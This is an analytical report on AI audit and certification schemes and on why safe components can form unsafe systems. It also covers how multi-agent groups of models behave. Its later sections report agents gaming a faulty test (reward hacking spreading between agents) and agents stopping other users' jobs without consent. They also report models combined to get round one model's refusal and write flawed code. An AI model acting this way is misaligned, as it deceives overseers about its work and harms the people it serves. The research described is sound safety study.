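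Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the accord's "four layers of controls and audits". Each company operates controls that monitor its models' capabilities and their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. An internal team checks that these controls work, and so does an independent external auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

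The outside auditor thus examines controls. The signatories make a larger claim, that the four layers together will give customers confidence that the technology itself is operating as intended. Working controls are useful, but they don't show that the model behaves as intended. An auditor could truthfully report that a company's monitoring detects what the company designed it to detect, while the model misbehaves in a way nobody thought to monitor.

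One of the controls does concern connections to other systems. Companies must keep their models from hacking technical systems or accessing them "in unintended ways". Mascellino links this commitment to recent incidents in which models under test got into outside systems. Read broadly, it could cover a model that misuses a customer's payment tool. But the accord lets each company decide how far its controls extend, and no signatory has to test its model with components from other suppliers.

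The accord also does not define who qualifies as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it leaves out what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, and would benefit if customers came to expect accredited assessors. But anyone can check this objection by comparing the accord with the Illinois statute, which contains rules on payment, financial interests and competence.

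Desai gives the example of a firm that helps a developer design its controls and then assesses them. The Illinois statute doesn't mention this situation directly, but it requires audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards, and accountants' standards usually stop auditors from reviewing their own work. How those standards apply to AI safety is less clear, because few people have audited a frontier developer.

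The accord originally had no deadlines. The White House published some on 3 December after a meeting with the companies, at which SpaceX took the place of xAI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

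The companies will therefore hire auditors at least a month before the deadline for the minimum standards. That may be sensible, since auditors need time to prepare, but an audit in the ISO/IEC sense cannot begin until its requirements are specified. Each company's standards will also be internal, so a pass at one may mean something different from a pass at another unless the companies agree on common standards, which they have promised to discuss at regular meetings.

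The December statement is also unclear about what the auditor should examine. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the commitment to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". Monitoring a model's safety differs from assessing whether a company's controls work, and it would require continuing access to the model. The September text supports the narrower reading, that the auditor assesses controls. Signing the accord probably won't excuse a company from the Illinois audit, because Illinois accepts substitutes only from federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that require equivalent audits.

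### Certificates for agents

None of these schemes examines a product like the refund assistant. AIUC-1 comes closer. It is a private standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up that also offers insurance for agents. A company can have its agent certified as a working system, including its tools and instructions, so an integrator can get a certificate for its own product.

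In October 2026 AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) announced that they would pair this certificate with a SOC 2 examination, an established check on technology suppliers. They describe the package as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Both organisations have an interest in its success, so their claim that the review is comprehensive warrants some caution.

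In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant gives an opinion on whether a company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality meet the AICPA's criteria. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. Neither type involves questioning a chatbot to see what it does. AIUC-1 adds technical tests of the agent, and Desai notes that testers repeat them every quarter.

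Repeated tests matter because an agent can change while its certificate stays the same. If the AI company updates the shop's model a week after a quarterly test, the certificate will be based on tests of the older model for almost three months. That gap is shorter than with annual tests, but the agent could still handle thousands of refunds in that time. The shop could close the gap by asking for a new test after every significant update, if its supplier announces those updates.

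AIUC-1 does test some connections. The version published in 2025 included quarterly outside tests of tool calls, the requests an agent sends to other software. If the shop had its assistant certified, testers could check whether a misleading message from a customer made the assistant send an improper instruction to the payment tool. This would give direct evidence about a link between two suppliers' components, but only for the messages and tools the testers tried.

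The certificate's scope determines whether the test includes the delivery agent. If the delivery firm's agent and the shop's assistant are tested and certified separately, the two certificates don't cover the pair. Each could pass alone, and the assistant could still mistake a return label for a returned kettle. Desai advises executives to find out what an assessor excluded, and buyers of her own firm's services should do the same.

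Under SOC 2, a company may leave a supplier's controls out of its examination if its report discloses the omission. The report also lists controls that the company assumes its customers operate. The payment company might assume, for example, that the shop protects its passwords and restricts which software can send payment instructions. The report resembles an assume-guarantee contract written in ordinary prose. But the accountant who examines the payment company doesn't check whether the shop meets the assumptions, so the shop has to read the list and check for itself.

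### Singapore's framework for agents

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, a template for companies to follow. The agency advises companies to assess risks before using an agent, limit the data and tools the agent can reach, and keep people accountable for what it does. It also advises them to test agents both individually and together, because agents that work together may produce problems that separate tests miss.

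For the refund assistant, this advice would mean connecting the shop's model to the delivery firm's real agent and checking what happens when a customer claims to have returned a kettle. Neither the state laws nor the White House accord requires such a test. The Singaporean framework is voluntary guidance, and following it doesn't lead to a certificate. If a supplier told the shop that it follows the framework, the shop would have to ask for the test results to know what that meant.

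### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Object | Examiner | Timing | What a buyer may conclude | Tests links between suppliers' components? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developer's framework and its models' catastrophic risks | The developer | Before each new model; framework reviewed yearly | The developer has published its approach and results | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | The developer | From January 2027 | Much the same | Not required |
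| Illinois SB 315 | Developer's compliance with the law and its own framework | Independent auditor | Yearly from 2028 | The developer substantially kept its promises | Not required |
| Federal review | Frontier model | Federal government | Before release | Officials did not block the release | Unknown; criteria unpublished |
| White House accord | Developer's controls | Internal team and outside auditor | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026; no date for results | The controls work as the developer intended | Not required |
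| SOC 2 | A company's controls | Accountant | On one date or over a period | The controls met the criteria, given the listed assumptions | No; the report discloses excluded suppliers |
| AIUC-1 | An agent and its maker's safeguards | Outside auditor and testers | Tests repeated quarterly | The agent met the standard as tested | Partly, through tool calls within scope |
| Singapore's framework | Agents and how companies manage them | The company itself | Before and during use | Nothing without seeing the results | Recommended, but nobody checks |

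## Can components that are each safe make an unsafe system?

Most of these schemes don't test the links between suppliers' components. This matters because safe components can make an unsafe system. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves this in a few lines for systems built from AI agents and tools. Cosimo Spera works at Minerva CQ, a Californian company, and a provisional patent covers the methods, so there may be a commercial interest in their success. The proof is correct and anyone can check it, but several of the results around it are incorrect.

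### Capabilities, rules and closure

In Spera's framework, a capability is anything a component enables a system to do, such as search a database or send an email. A rule states that a set of capabilities produces others, but only when the whole set is present. For example, a safe-deposit box with two locks opens only with both the customer's key and the bank's key.

The closure of a set of capabilities is everything the set can lead to. To find it, one starts with the capabilities the system has, applies every rule whose preconditions are all present, adds the results, and repeats until nothing new appears. Someone must also draw up a forbidden set F of capabilities the system must never have. A set of capabilities A is safe if its closure contains nothing from F, or cl(A) ∩ F = ∅.

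The proof needs only three capabilities and one rule. The capabilities are reading private records, sending outside messages and leaking private records. The rule is that any system with the first two capabilities also has the third. Only leaking private records is forbidden.

| Starting capabilities | Does the rule fire? | Closure | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read private records | No, the system can't send anything | Read private records | Yes |
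| Send outside messages | No, the system has no records to send | Send outside messages | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Both, plus leak private records | No |

Components that are each safe can make an unsafe system if two capabilities are dangerous only in combination. Two components that each supply one of these capabilities would both pass a safety check, but a system containing both components would fail it.

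The refund assistant contains this combination. The records tool gives the model a customer's address and past purchases, and the connecting software carries the model's questions to the delivery firm's agent. The auditor's finding that the tool serves only accounts with permission is still correct, because the shop's account has permission. But the model can now copy a customer's entire purchase history into a question it sends to the delivery firm's agent about a parcel.

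"Unsafe" here means that the system could do something forbidden, whether or not it ever does. Even if the shop's model sent queries about a million parcels without revealing anything it shouldn't, the closure would still include the leak. The definition therefore suits questions about access and permissions better than questions about error rates, such as how often the assistant refunds the wrong person.

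Spera points out that the failure depends on the joint precondition. If every rule had only one precondition, anything the combined system can do would follow, rule by rule, from a single starting capability. The component that supplied this capability could have reached the same result by itself, so safe components would always make a safe system.

Spera concludes that no architecture can rely solely on component-level guarantees, however carefully engineers design the components. This goes further than the theorem, which establishes that safety in this sense doesn't always carry over from components to the whole system. A single example is enough to prove that. But some component checks are stricter. If auditors confirmed that none of the components can send outside messages, and no rule produced that capability in another way, then no combination of those components could leak records.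 The proof shows that it isn't enough to check whether each component can reach the forbidden result by itself. Assume-guarantee contracts are one way to set stronger requirements for components.

*Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) translates the framework into Datalog, a simple language for deriving facts from rules, and concludes that any system with joint rules will show the same failure. This is also too strong. An assistant might be able to issue an invoice once it has both a price and an address. That is a joint rule, but it is harmless unless someone has forbidden invoices or something they lead to.

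### An old problem in computer security

Spera acknowledges that the mathematical observation is old. Logicians have long known that two sets of facts can jointly imply something that neither implies alone, and security specialists have spent decades studying how attackers combine harmless permissions into dangerous ones. Spera claims to contribute a new, precise version for AI agents.

Computer scientists met a subtler form of the problem in the 1980s, when they were designing computers that hold both secret and public data. They wanted a property called noninterference, which means that people with public access see exactly the same outputs as they would if the secret users had entered nothing. McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, showed that connecting systems that each have a secrecy property of this kind can produce a system that lacks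 it.

*Lecture 12, April 24* (2026), from a UC Davis course on computer security, gives an example with three programs, Hughie, Louie and Dewey, that each satisfy noninterference. Hughie reads a stream of secret bits but has no output, so by itself it can't reveal anything. Louie and Dewey write to a public noticeboard but receive no input, so they have no secrets to reveal.

Now someone connects them so that Louie can leave messages for Hughie in one mailbox, and Dewey can leave messages in another. Each mailbox holds one message, and a program that tries to add to a full mailbox has to wait. Louie sends two messages and then writes 0 on the noticeboard. Dewey sends two messages and then writes 1.

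If the next secret bit is 0, Hughie takes the message from Louie's mailbox. This makes room for Louie's second message, so Louie writes 0. Dewey's mailbox is still full, so Dewey waits. If the secret bit is 1, Hughie empties Dewey's mailbox instead, and Dewey writes 1 while Louie waits. Hughie uses a third mailbox to know when to read the next bit. After enough rounds, the noticeboard holds an exact copy of the secret.

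The secret escapes through the waiting, even though Hughie never sends a message. Nobody examining Hughie alone would list the waiting as an output, and an examiner who looked only at declared interfaces would miss this channel between the components.

Later work showed that whether a secrecy property still holds after systems are combined can depend on how they are connected. McLean, in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, studied several such properties, including a generalised form of noninterference that he credits to McCullough. This property still holds when one system feeds its output into another and nothing comes back, but it doesn't generally hold with feedback, where a system's output can return to it as input. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference composes without feedback, and devised a way of connecting systems that preserves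 it when there is feedback.

The refund assistant involves feedback, because each answer from the delivery agent affects the model's next question, so the reassuring results for one-way connections don't apply to it. McLean also describes a stricter property, separability, which still holds when components are connected with feedback. But separability requires that public events can't affect secret ones, and the assistant can't do its job unless a customer's message triggers a search of the shop's private records.

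The US National Computer Security Center published a technical report on this problem in June 1992, Tinto's *The Design and Evaluation of INFOSEC Systems*. More recently, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* examined a secrecy condition that several practical programming tools enforce, and found that two systems that each meet it can become insecure when they run in parallel. SoS-VO's *Secure composition of systems and policies*, a research project's web page, reports that attackers have exploited interactions between components in web browsers, network protocols and other software.

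### Three claims that fail

Spera builds on the central theorem, offering advice on which capabilities to add to a system, a method for listing dangerous combinations, and a map of everything a system can safely acquire. Each of these relies on a claim that is wrong or that Spera misdescribes.

The advice relies on diminishing returns, which mathematicians call submodularity. This means a new capability never adds more to a large collection than to a smaller one inside it. Spera claims that this is true of closures, but the three-capability example contradicts it. Starting from nothing, "read private records" and "send outside messages" each enlarge the closure by one when added alone. With diminishing returns, the two together could add at most two, but they add three because combining them also creates the ability to leak.

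Spera uses the claim to promise that a simple method will achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain. The method repeatedly adds whichever capability enlarges the closure most at that step. Suppose a company can add two capabilities to its system. One candidate unlocks one further capability, for a gain of two. Two other candidates unlock nothing separately but unlock ten further capabilities together, for a gain of twelve. The method picks the first candidate and then gains one more by adding either of the others. Its total gain is three, which is 25% of the best possible gain.

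A different proof wouldn't establish the claim that closures have diminishing returns. The claim holds only when combinations never produce anything that their parts don't produce separately. In such systems, safe components always make a safe whole, so the central theorem doesn't apply. The theorem depends on a joint rule, which also makes the claim false.

The claim about dangerous combinations concerns minimally unsafe sets, which are unsafe but become safe if any single capability is removed. Spera states that deciding whether a given set is minimally unsafe is coNP-complete, which would mean that computer scientists know no fast general method for it. Spera repeats this in the work on Datalog.

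But there is a fast method that uses only the closure. It checks that the closure of the whole set contains something forbidden, then leaves out each capability in turn and checks that the closure of the rest contains nothing forbidden. For ten capabilities, this takes eleven closure computations. Smaller subsets don't need checking, because removing capabilities never enlarges a closure. If the problem were coNP-complete, this method would prove that P equals NP, which would overturn much of computer science. So the mistake is far more likely to be in the hardness claim.

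Listing every minimally unsafe set can take far more work than checking one combination. If a forbidden action requires thirty permissions and a system can obtain each in two ways, there are more than a billion such sets (2³⁰). Spera wants to compute the list once so that software can quickly check new combinations against it, but nobody needs the list to check a particular combination, because computing that combination's closure gives the answer directly.

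The map of safe acquisitions relies on what Spera calls the first-step lemma, which says that any capability a system lacks and could safely add must lie on the "near-miss frontier". This frontier is the set of capabilities that are each the only missing precondition of some rule. A capability that appears in no rule is a counterexample. For instance, the shop could safely give its assistant the ability to translate into Welsh, but if no rule has translation as a precondition, translation isn't on the frontier.

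The lemma also fails on the three-capability example. Suppose the assistant can neither read records nor send messages. It could safely gain the ability to read records, but the frontier is empty because the rule for leaking has two unmet preconditions rather than one. An auditor who watched only the frontier would see nothing, although the assistant is two steps from a leak. The map also includes a short list of the capabilities with the largest gains, which might catch some omissions, depending on its length. Spera presents the map as a complete account for auditors, but the proof of completeness needs the lemma.

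None of these errors affects the central theorem, whose proof uses only the definition of closure and one rule.

### A worked example with a mistake in it

Spera (2026), in *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure*, applies the framework to a telephone company's customer service, a setting much like the refund assistant. There are twelve capabilities and six rules. The company forbids its agents to change payment details or export account data in bulk. Three of the rules matter here:

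- An agent that can work out what a customer wants can read billing histories.
- An agent that can also look up customers can read payment histories.
- An agent that can read both billing and payment histories can export account data in bulk.

Spera describes a billing agent, a service agent and a payment agent, and says that each is safe alone but that danger arises when the billing and payment agents work together. But all three agents can look up customers and work out what they want. By the rules above, each can therefore read both kinds of history and export account data without help from the others.

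The same oversight affects the safeguard. Spera lists two minimally unsafe sets and proposes to block any combination of agents that contains one of them. The list omits the pair "work out what the customer wants" and "look up the customer", which are each harmless alone but unsafe together. In a sample session, the safeguard approves this pair at the second step.

The example has only six rules, but the framework's analysis was done by hand and missed the problem. A short program would have found it at once. An integrator with hundreds of rules should use software to compute the closure.

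### The hard part is knowing the rules

Spera gives an efficient algorithm for that computation. It keeps a count of each rule's missing preconditions. Whenever the system gains a capability, the algorithm lowers the count for every rule that needs it. When a rule's count reaches zero, the algorithm adds that rule's results to the system's capabilities.

With n capabilities, m rules and at most k preconditions per rule, the work grows in proportion to n + mk. A system with 10,000 capabilities and 50,000 rules of up to five preconditions each would need about 260,000 basic steps, which an ordinary laptop can do in less than a second. To check a combination of components, the integrator puts all their capabilities into one set and runs the program. Checking an addition often takes even less work. If a new tool's rule needs a capability the system can't reach, the closure stays the same.

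The theorem is not much of an obstacle once somebody has written down the rules, though getting them right is the hard part. Safe components can still make an unsafe system, but the integrator can find out before switching it on.

For example, Spera assumes the telephone company's rule that an agent able to read billing and payment histories can also export data in bulk. Whether it can depends on the software, which would have to let the agent repeat its searches for thousands of customers and store the results somewhere. If the company limited each session to one customer's data, the rule would be false, and all three agents would be safe.

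An unnecessary rule like this causes a false alarm. A missing rule is worse because the program then reports that a dangerous system is safe. Suppose the shop adds a tool for fetching web pages and labels it read-only. To fetch a page, the tool must send the page's address to another company's computer, and an address can contain other text. The tool can therefore send messages outside the shop, but an integrator who thought of it as a way of reading might never write that down.

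Language models make this harder, because they can do many things that nobody listed when connecting them. Model evaluations can reveal that a model can write working code or get around a filter. But a rule about what happens when the same model uses both the records tool and the delivery agent covers more than one supplier's product. Only the shop can write that rule, because the database firm doesn't know about the delivery agent and the delivery firm doesn't know what is in the records.

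The framework also can't easily represent safeguards. Spera acknowledges that it doesn't directly cover capabilities that someone can revoke, rules that fire only some of the time, or capabilities whose meaning depends on context. Within the framework, adding a component can never make an unsafe system safe, but the shop could make its system safe by adding a filter that passes only parcel numbers to the delivery agent. To represent the filter, the shop would have to delete or rewrite the rule about leaks.

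For the same reason, it is risky in practice to rely on Spera's claim that the safety check doesn't need repeating when an agent leaves. The claim holds if the agent only contributed capabilities, but if it also reviewed outgoing messages, its departure could make the system unsafe.

### How common are joint preconditions?

Joint preconditions are common enough to matter. Spera examined 900 records of AI agents carrying out tasks with several tools, taken from two public collections, ToolBench and TaskBench, and found at least one step with joint preconditions in 42.6% of them (47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench). Such steps occur in ordinary tasks. In Spera's example of a trip to Paris, the system can book a flight only after it has found the best price and checked the visa requirements.

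The figure measures how common these dependencies are, not how often harm occurs. Nobody had defined a forbidden set for the 900 tasks, and booking a flight is what the traveller wanted. Spera notes that the results do not show that any safety incident occurred.

Spera's follow-up makes two claims that the original experiment does not support. That experiment also tested a planning program that could start a step before all its preconditions were ready. When the tools responded at different times, the program did this in 38.2% of the cases with joint preconditions. This is a planning error, like trying to book the flight before checking the visa. In the follow-up, Spera describes the same errors as cases in which two safe sets combined to produce something forbidden, and attributes the records to the telephone company's system.

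The 42.6% figure is provisional even as a measure of dependencies. An automatic rule identified the joint preconditions in ToolBench, and two people checked a tenth of the records. They agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level), but the automatic rule could still be systematically wrong. Spera planned to repeat the count on two more collections with independent labels, and those results were still pending in the March 2026 text. The count still suggests that the kind of rule the theorem needs is common in everyday tool use.

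### An experiment with pairs of models

The theorem shows that safe components can form an unsafe system, and Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested this on real language models in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They reasoned that many harmful tasks require both skill and willingness. The leading models of the time had the skill but refused to help, while weaker models were willing but often not good enough. Someone who divides a task between the two may therefore get a result that neither would produce alone.

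In the main test, the models had to write programs with deliberate security flaws. The test used 100 programming tasks with three possible flaws each, for a total of 300 examples. An attempt succeeded if the program did its job and contained the chosen flaw. The researchers compared each pair of models with two baselines, a single model given the whole task in one request and a single model that did the task in stages. If dividing the task were all that mattered, the single model working in stages should have done as well as the pair.

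The most capable model in the test, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, never succeeded alone. The results for the weaker models varied a great deal.

| Weaker model | Success alone (better of the two baselines) | Success with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 10.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% |

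The best-known result, for Llama 2 70B, is also the largest jump in the table: its success rate rose from about 3% to 43%. Mixtral gained only six percentage points with the same partner, which could be partly chance given the margins of error. Mistral 7B is hard to call a safe component because it succeeded on its own in almost a quarter of the examples. The experiment supports the claim that combining models can greatly increase misuse, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the pair.

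GPT-4 judged which attempts had succeeded, and Claude 3 Opus helped create the tasks. Jones and colleagues acknowledge both as limitations and explain that having experts judge all 12,000 outputs would have cost too much. Scoring errors are unlikely to account for a rise from 3% to 43%, though they could easily affect the smaller gains. The researchers also report large increases for explicit images, hacking scripts and manipulative social media posts.

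These numbers come from models that date from 2023 and early 2024. Freely available models have improved so much since then that many could probably write such programs without a stronger partner. Jones and colleagues expected the danger to grow as both models in a pair improved, because better models generally made more successful pairs in their tests. But if the weaker model can do a task alone, combining it with another adds little, and the danger from combinations would shift to harder tasks that only the leading models can do.

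An important difference from the refund assistant is that nobody in the experiment assembled a product. The person combining the models chose them freely, and the models' developers had no contract with each other and no way of knowing about the combination. An integrator can compute a closure for the parts it has bought, but Anthropic couldn't have computed one for every model that a stranger might use alongside its own.

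A certificate that Claude 3 Opus refused to write flawed programs in this test would have been accurate, but it would not have ruled out someone using the model's harmless answers, together with a second model, to produce such programs. To prevent that, Anthropic would have had to make the model refuse many innocent programming requests, which would have made it considerably less useful to honest users.

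A similar problem can arise inside a single model. Developers can load several adapters (small add-ons that adjust a model's behaviour) at once, and checking each one separately doesn't show how the model behaves with all of them loaded.

Jones and colleagues recommend that developers test their models in combination with other models for as long as they are in use, since any new release by another company could create a new risk. A model's test results can therefore become outdated even if the model never changes. No developer can test every combination, so someone would have to choose the most worrying ones.

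## Do AI agents behave differently in groups than alone?

Combinations of different models are hard to test, but many products contain only copies of one model. A company might run nine copies as a software team, with one as manager and eight as programmers. The model's developer will usually have tested one copy at a time. Those results may not carry over to the team, because recent experiments show that a group of copies often behaves differently from a single copy, and that the size of the difference is hard to predict.

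A bad result from a group can have three explanations. The single agent may already have had the fault, in which case a better test of one agent would have found it. The group may have created the fault, for instance through how it divided the work. Or the group may have amplified a fault that a single agent rarely shows. To tell these apart, researchers have to run the same model alone on the same task and compare the results.

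### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) sort group failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. Two of their categories, miscoordination and collusion, also appear in the EU's Code of Practice. They use miscoordination for failures among agents that share a goal, and they extend collusion beyond price-fixing to agents that work together towards something their developers would object to. They add conflict, in which agents with different but partly overlapping goals reach a result that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others.

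Their example of miscoordination involves two driving models. The researchers trained one on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an ambulance and the other on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. When the two met in simulated traffic, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 cases, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each model followed the convention it had learned, so testing either one on roads with that convention would not have revealed the problem.

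The driving models were based on GPT-3.5, which is now very old. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as models get better at communicating. They are less optimistic about conflict and collusion, which stem partly from the agents' goals and so could get worse as agents become more capable.

### Nine agents and nobody in charge of safety

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine on the same programming tasks, using five models from Anthropic's Claude family. All the agents in a team ran on the same model. A manager divided the program into eight modules and gave one to each of eight programmers, who shared a folder of files but couldn't message each other.

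In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

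The other task was to write a program that recommends 50 news articles, with at most 5% misinformation and at least five million views. Misinformation attracted the most readers, so these goals conflicted too. Only 45 of the 90 test articles were free of misinformation, so a list of 50 couldn't have met the safety goal even if the agents had ignored readership.

The table gives the number of percentage points by which the team's average safety score fell below the lone agent's.

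| Model | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 3.1 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 16.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | 12.0 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 14.6 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 13.8 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the smallest gap on the news task and the largest on the other. An integrator who had seen only the news results would have concluded that teams of Mythos agents were nearly as safe as a single agent.

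A small gap between a team and a lone agent doesn't show that the team is safe, either. Sonnet 4.6's team did about as well as its lone agent on sepsis, but an improved version of the team caught 18 percentage points more cases than the lone agent did. The lone agent must therefore have been missing many patients already, whereas most of Mythos Preview's fault came from the team arrangement.

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, the effect psychologists have seen in bystanders who each leave an emergency to someone else. They had another model read the agents' logs and record whether any agent ran the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, all three happened less often in teams of nine than with a single agent, even though any of the nine could have done them.

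Across the five models, lone agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams did. Adjusting statistically for the three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. This is good evidence that a lack of checking explains much of the gap, but it isn't proof, because the researchers assigned the team arrangements at random but only observed the checking, and the model that read the logs had access to each run's outcome. On the news task, the same adjustment reduced the difference only from 12 points to 10, so something else must explain most of that gap.

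The programmers' behaviour wasn't obviously wrong. Developers train models to keep to their instructions, and an agent that rewrites its colleagues' code uninvited could do a lot of damage. An agent whose instructions cover the entire program is also responsible for checking the result, but when each agent's instructions cover only an eighth of it, there may be no agent responsible for checking the whole.

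Some obvious remedies didn't work reliably. Reviewing each programmer's code made little difference, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety didn't help either. The best remedy was to appoint one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change anyone's code, and have the manager write a safety document for everyone. On the sepsis task, this raised the team's score by 32 points, which put it above the lone agent's. On the news task, it added 8.5 points, about two thirds of what the team needed to match the lone agent.

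The researchers also had agents write consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. A model graded the proposals and rated those from teams of Opus 4.1 agents as less ethical than those from lone agents. Opus 4.7 showed some gaps between teams and lone agents, and the other models showed smaller ones. These results are harder to interpret because many runs had no score. In the worst case, the analysis left out 124 of 150 lone-agent runs, some because the agent produced no proposal. If some of those agents had refused on ethical grounds, leaving them out would hide the behaviour the researchers wanted to measure.

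### How one cheat becomes many

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each with a plan fixed in advance. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. About 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

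Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and told agents to stop and explain if a task was impossible. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

Working alone, 7% of agents cheated, compared with 33% of agents in teams of 4 and 16 in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid describes the cheating as emerging spontaneously in teams, but a sentence that appeared only in the team instructions caused most of this early cheating. It stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave lone agents this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and when Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did. Testing one agent with the team instructions would therefore have revealed the problem.

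The group did amplify the cheating afterwards. Agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which labelled each piece as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. With one accepted cheat in the record, gpt-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and gpt-5.6-terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

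However, an agent may not need teammates to be influenced this way. In one experiment, Vaid presented the same cheat either as a teammate's work or as the agent's own earlier attempt. All 84 agents copied the cheat when it was presented as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 copied it when it was presented as their own. Most of the effect seems to come from seeing a cheat that worked and won approval. A developer could therefore test for it by giving a single agent an invented record of such a cheat, but a test that starts with an empty record would miss it.

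Catching a cheat didn't always stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came before the cheat was accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't label the cheat, compared with 82% when the record labelled it as accepted.

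Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, and planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network. Agents saw the code of six neighbours without labels. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when the honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

The number of agents didn't matter much by itself. In teams of 256 with an empty record, 2 of 159 agents cheated. The cheating in the networks stopped on the second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

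An online shop running many copies of a refund assistant could have a similar problem. Suppose one copy refunds a customer without proof of return, and the payment tool marks the refund "completed" in a shared log. The other copies might read the log and treat the refund as a precedent. Nobody has tested this, and all of Vaid's tasks involved programming, but the shop could easily try it.

### When each user has their own agent

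The programmers in these teams shared a goal, but agents that work for different people often have to compete. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator serving every user with teams in which each user had their own agent, using 77 scenarios in four simulated settings. In one, researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers competed to get their fixes into a piece of software before a deadline. In a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, which had to rebook anyone it displaced.

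| Setting and measure | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per user, with messaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, % of best possible value | Opus 5 | 64 | 30 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 32 | 12 |
| Software deadline, % of best possible value | Opus 5 | 92 | 81 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic, % of urgent cases handled successfully | Opus 5 | 84 | 71 |
| | Sonnet 5 | 74 | 65 |

Sonnet 5's coordinator achieved only 32% of the possible value from the computing budget, so much of the problem was already present with a single agent. Splitting the work among several agents made it worse. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Larger teams also did worse when they spent more of the budget on jobs that never finished. This waste fits Hammond and colleagues' definition of conflict because it helped none of the users.

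Some behaviour had no equivalent in a single-user test. Agents using the GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Agents using Opus 5 never did this. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a test that measured only the group's total would have rewarded it.

The fourth setting involved personal assistants arranging a shared meal or trip. The coordinator honoured one user's specific request about twice as often as the teams did. In almost every team run, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request, but in a third to a half of runs it placed the order before the message reached it. When the researchers reran Opus 5's failures and blocked orders until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% of reruns without the block. So part of the fault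 lay in the software that delivered the messages, which tests of the model or of a single agent would not examine.

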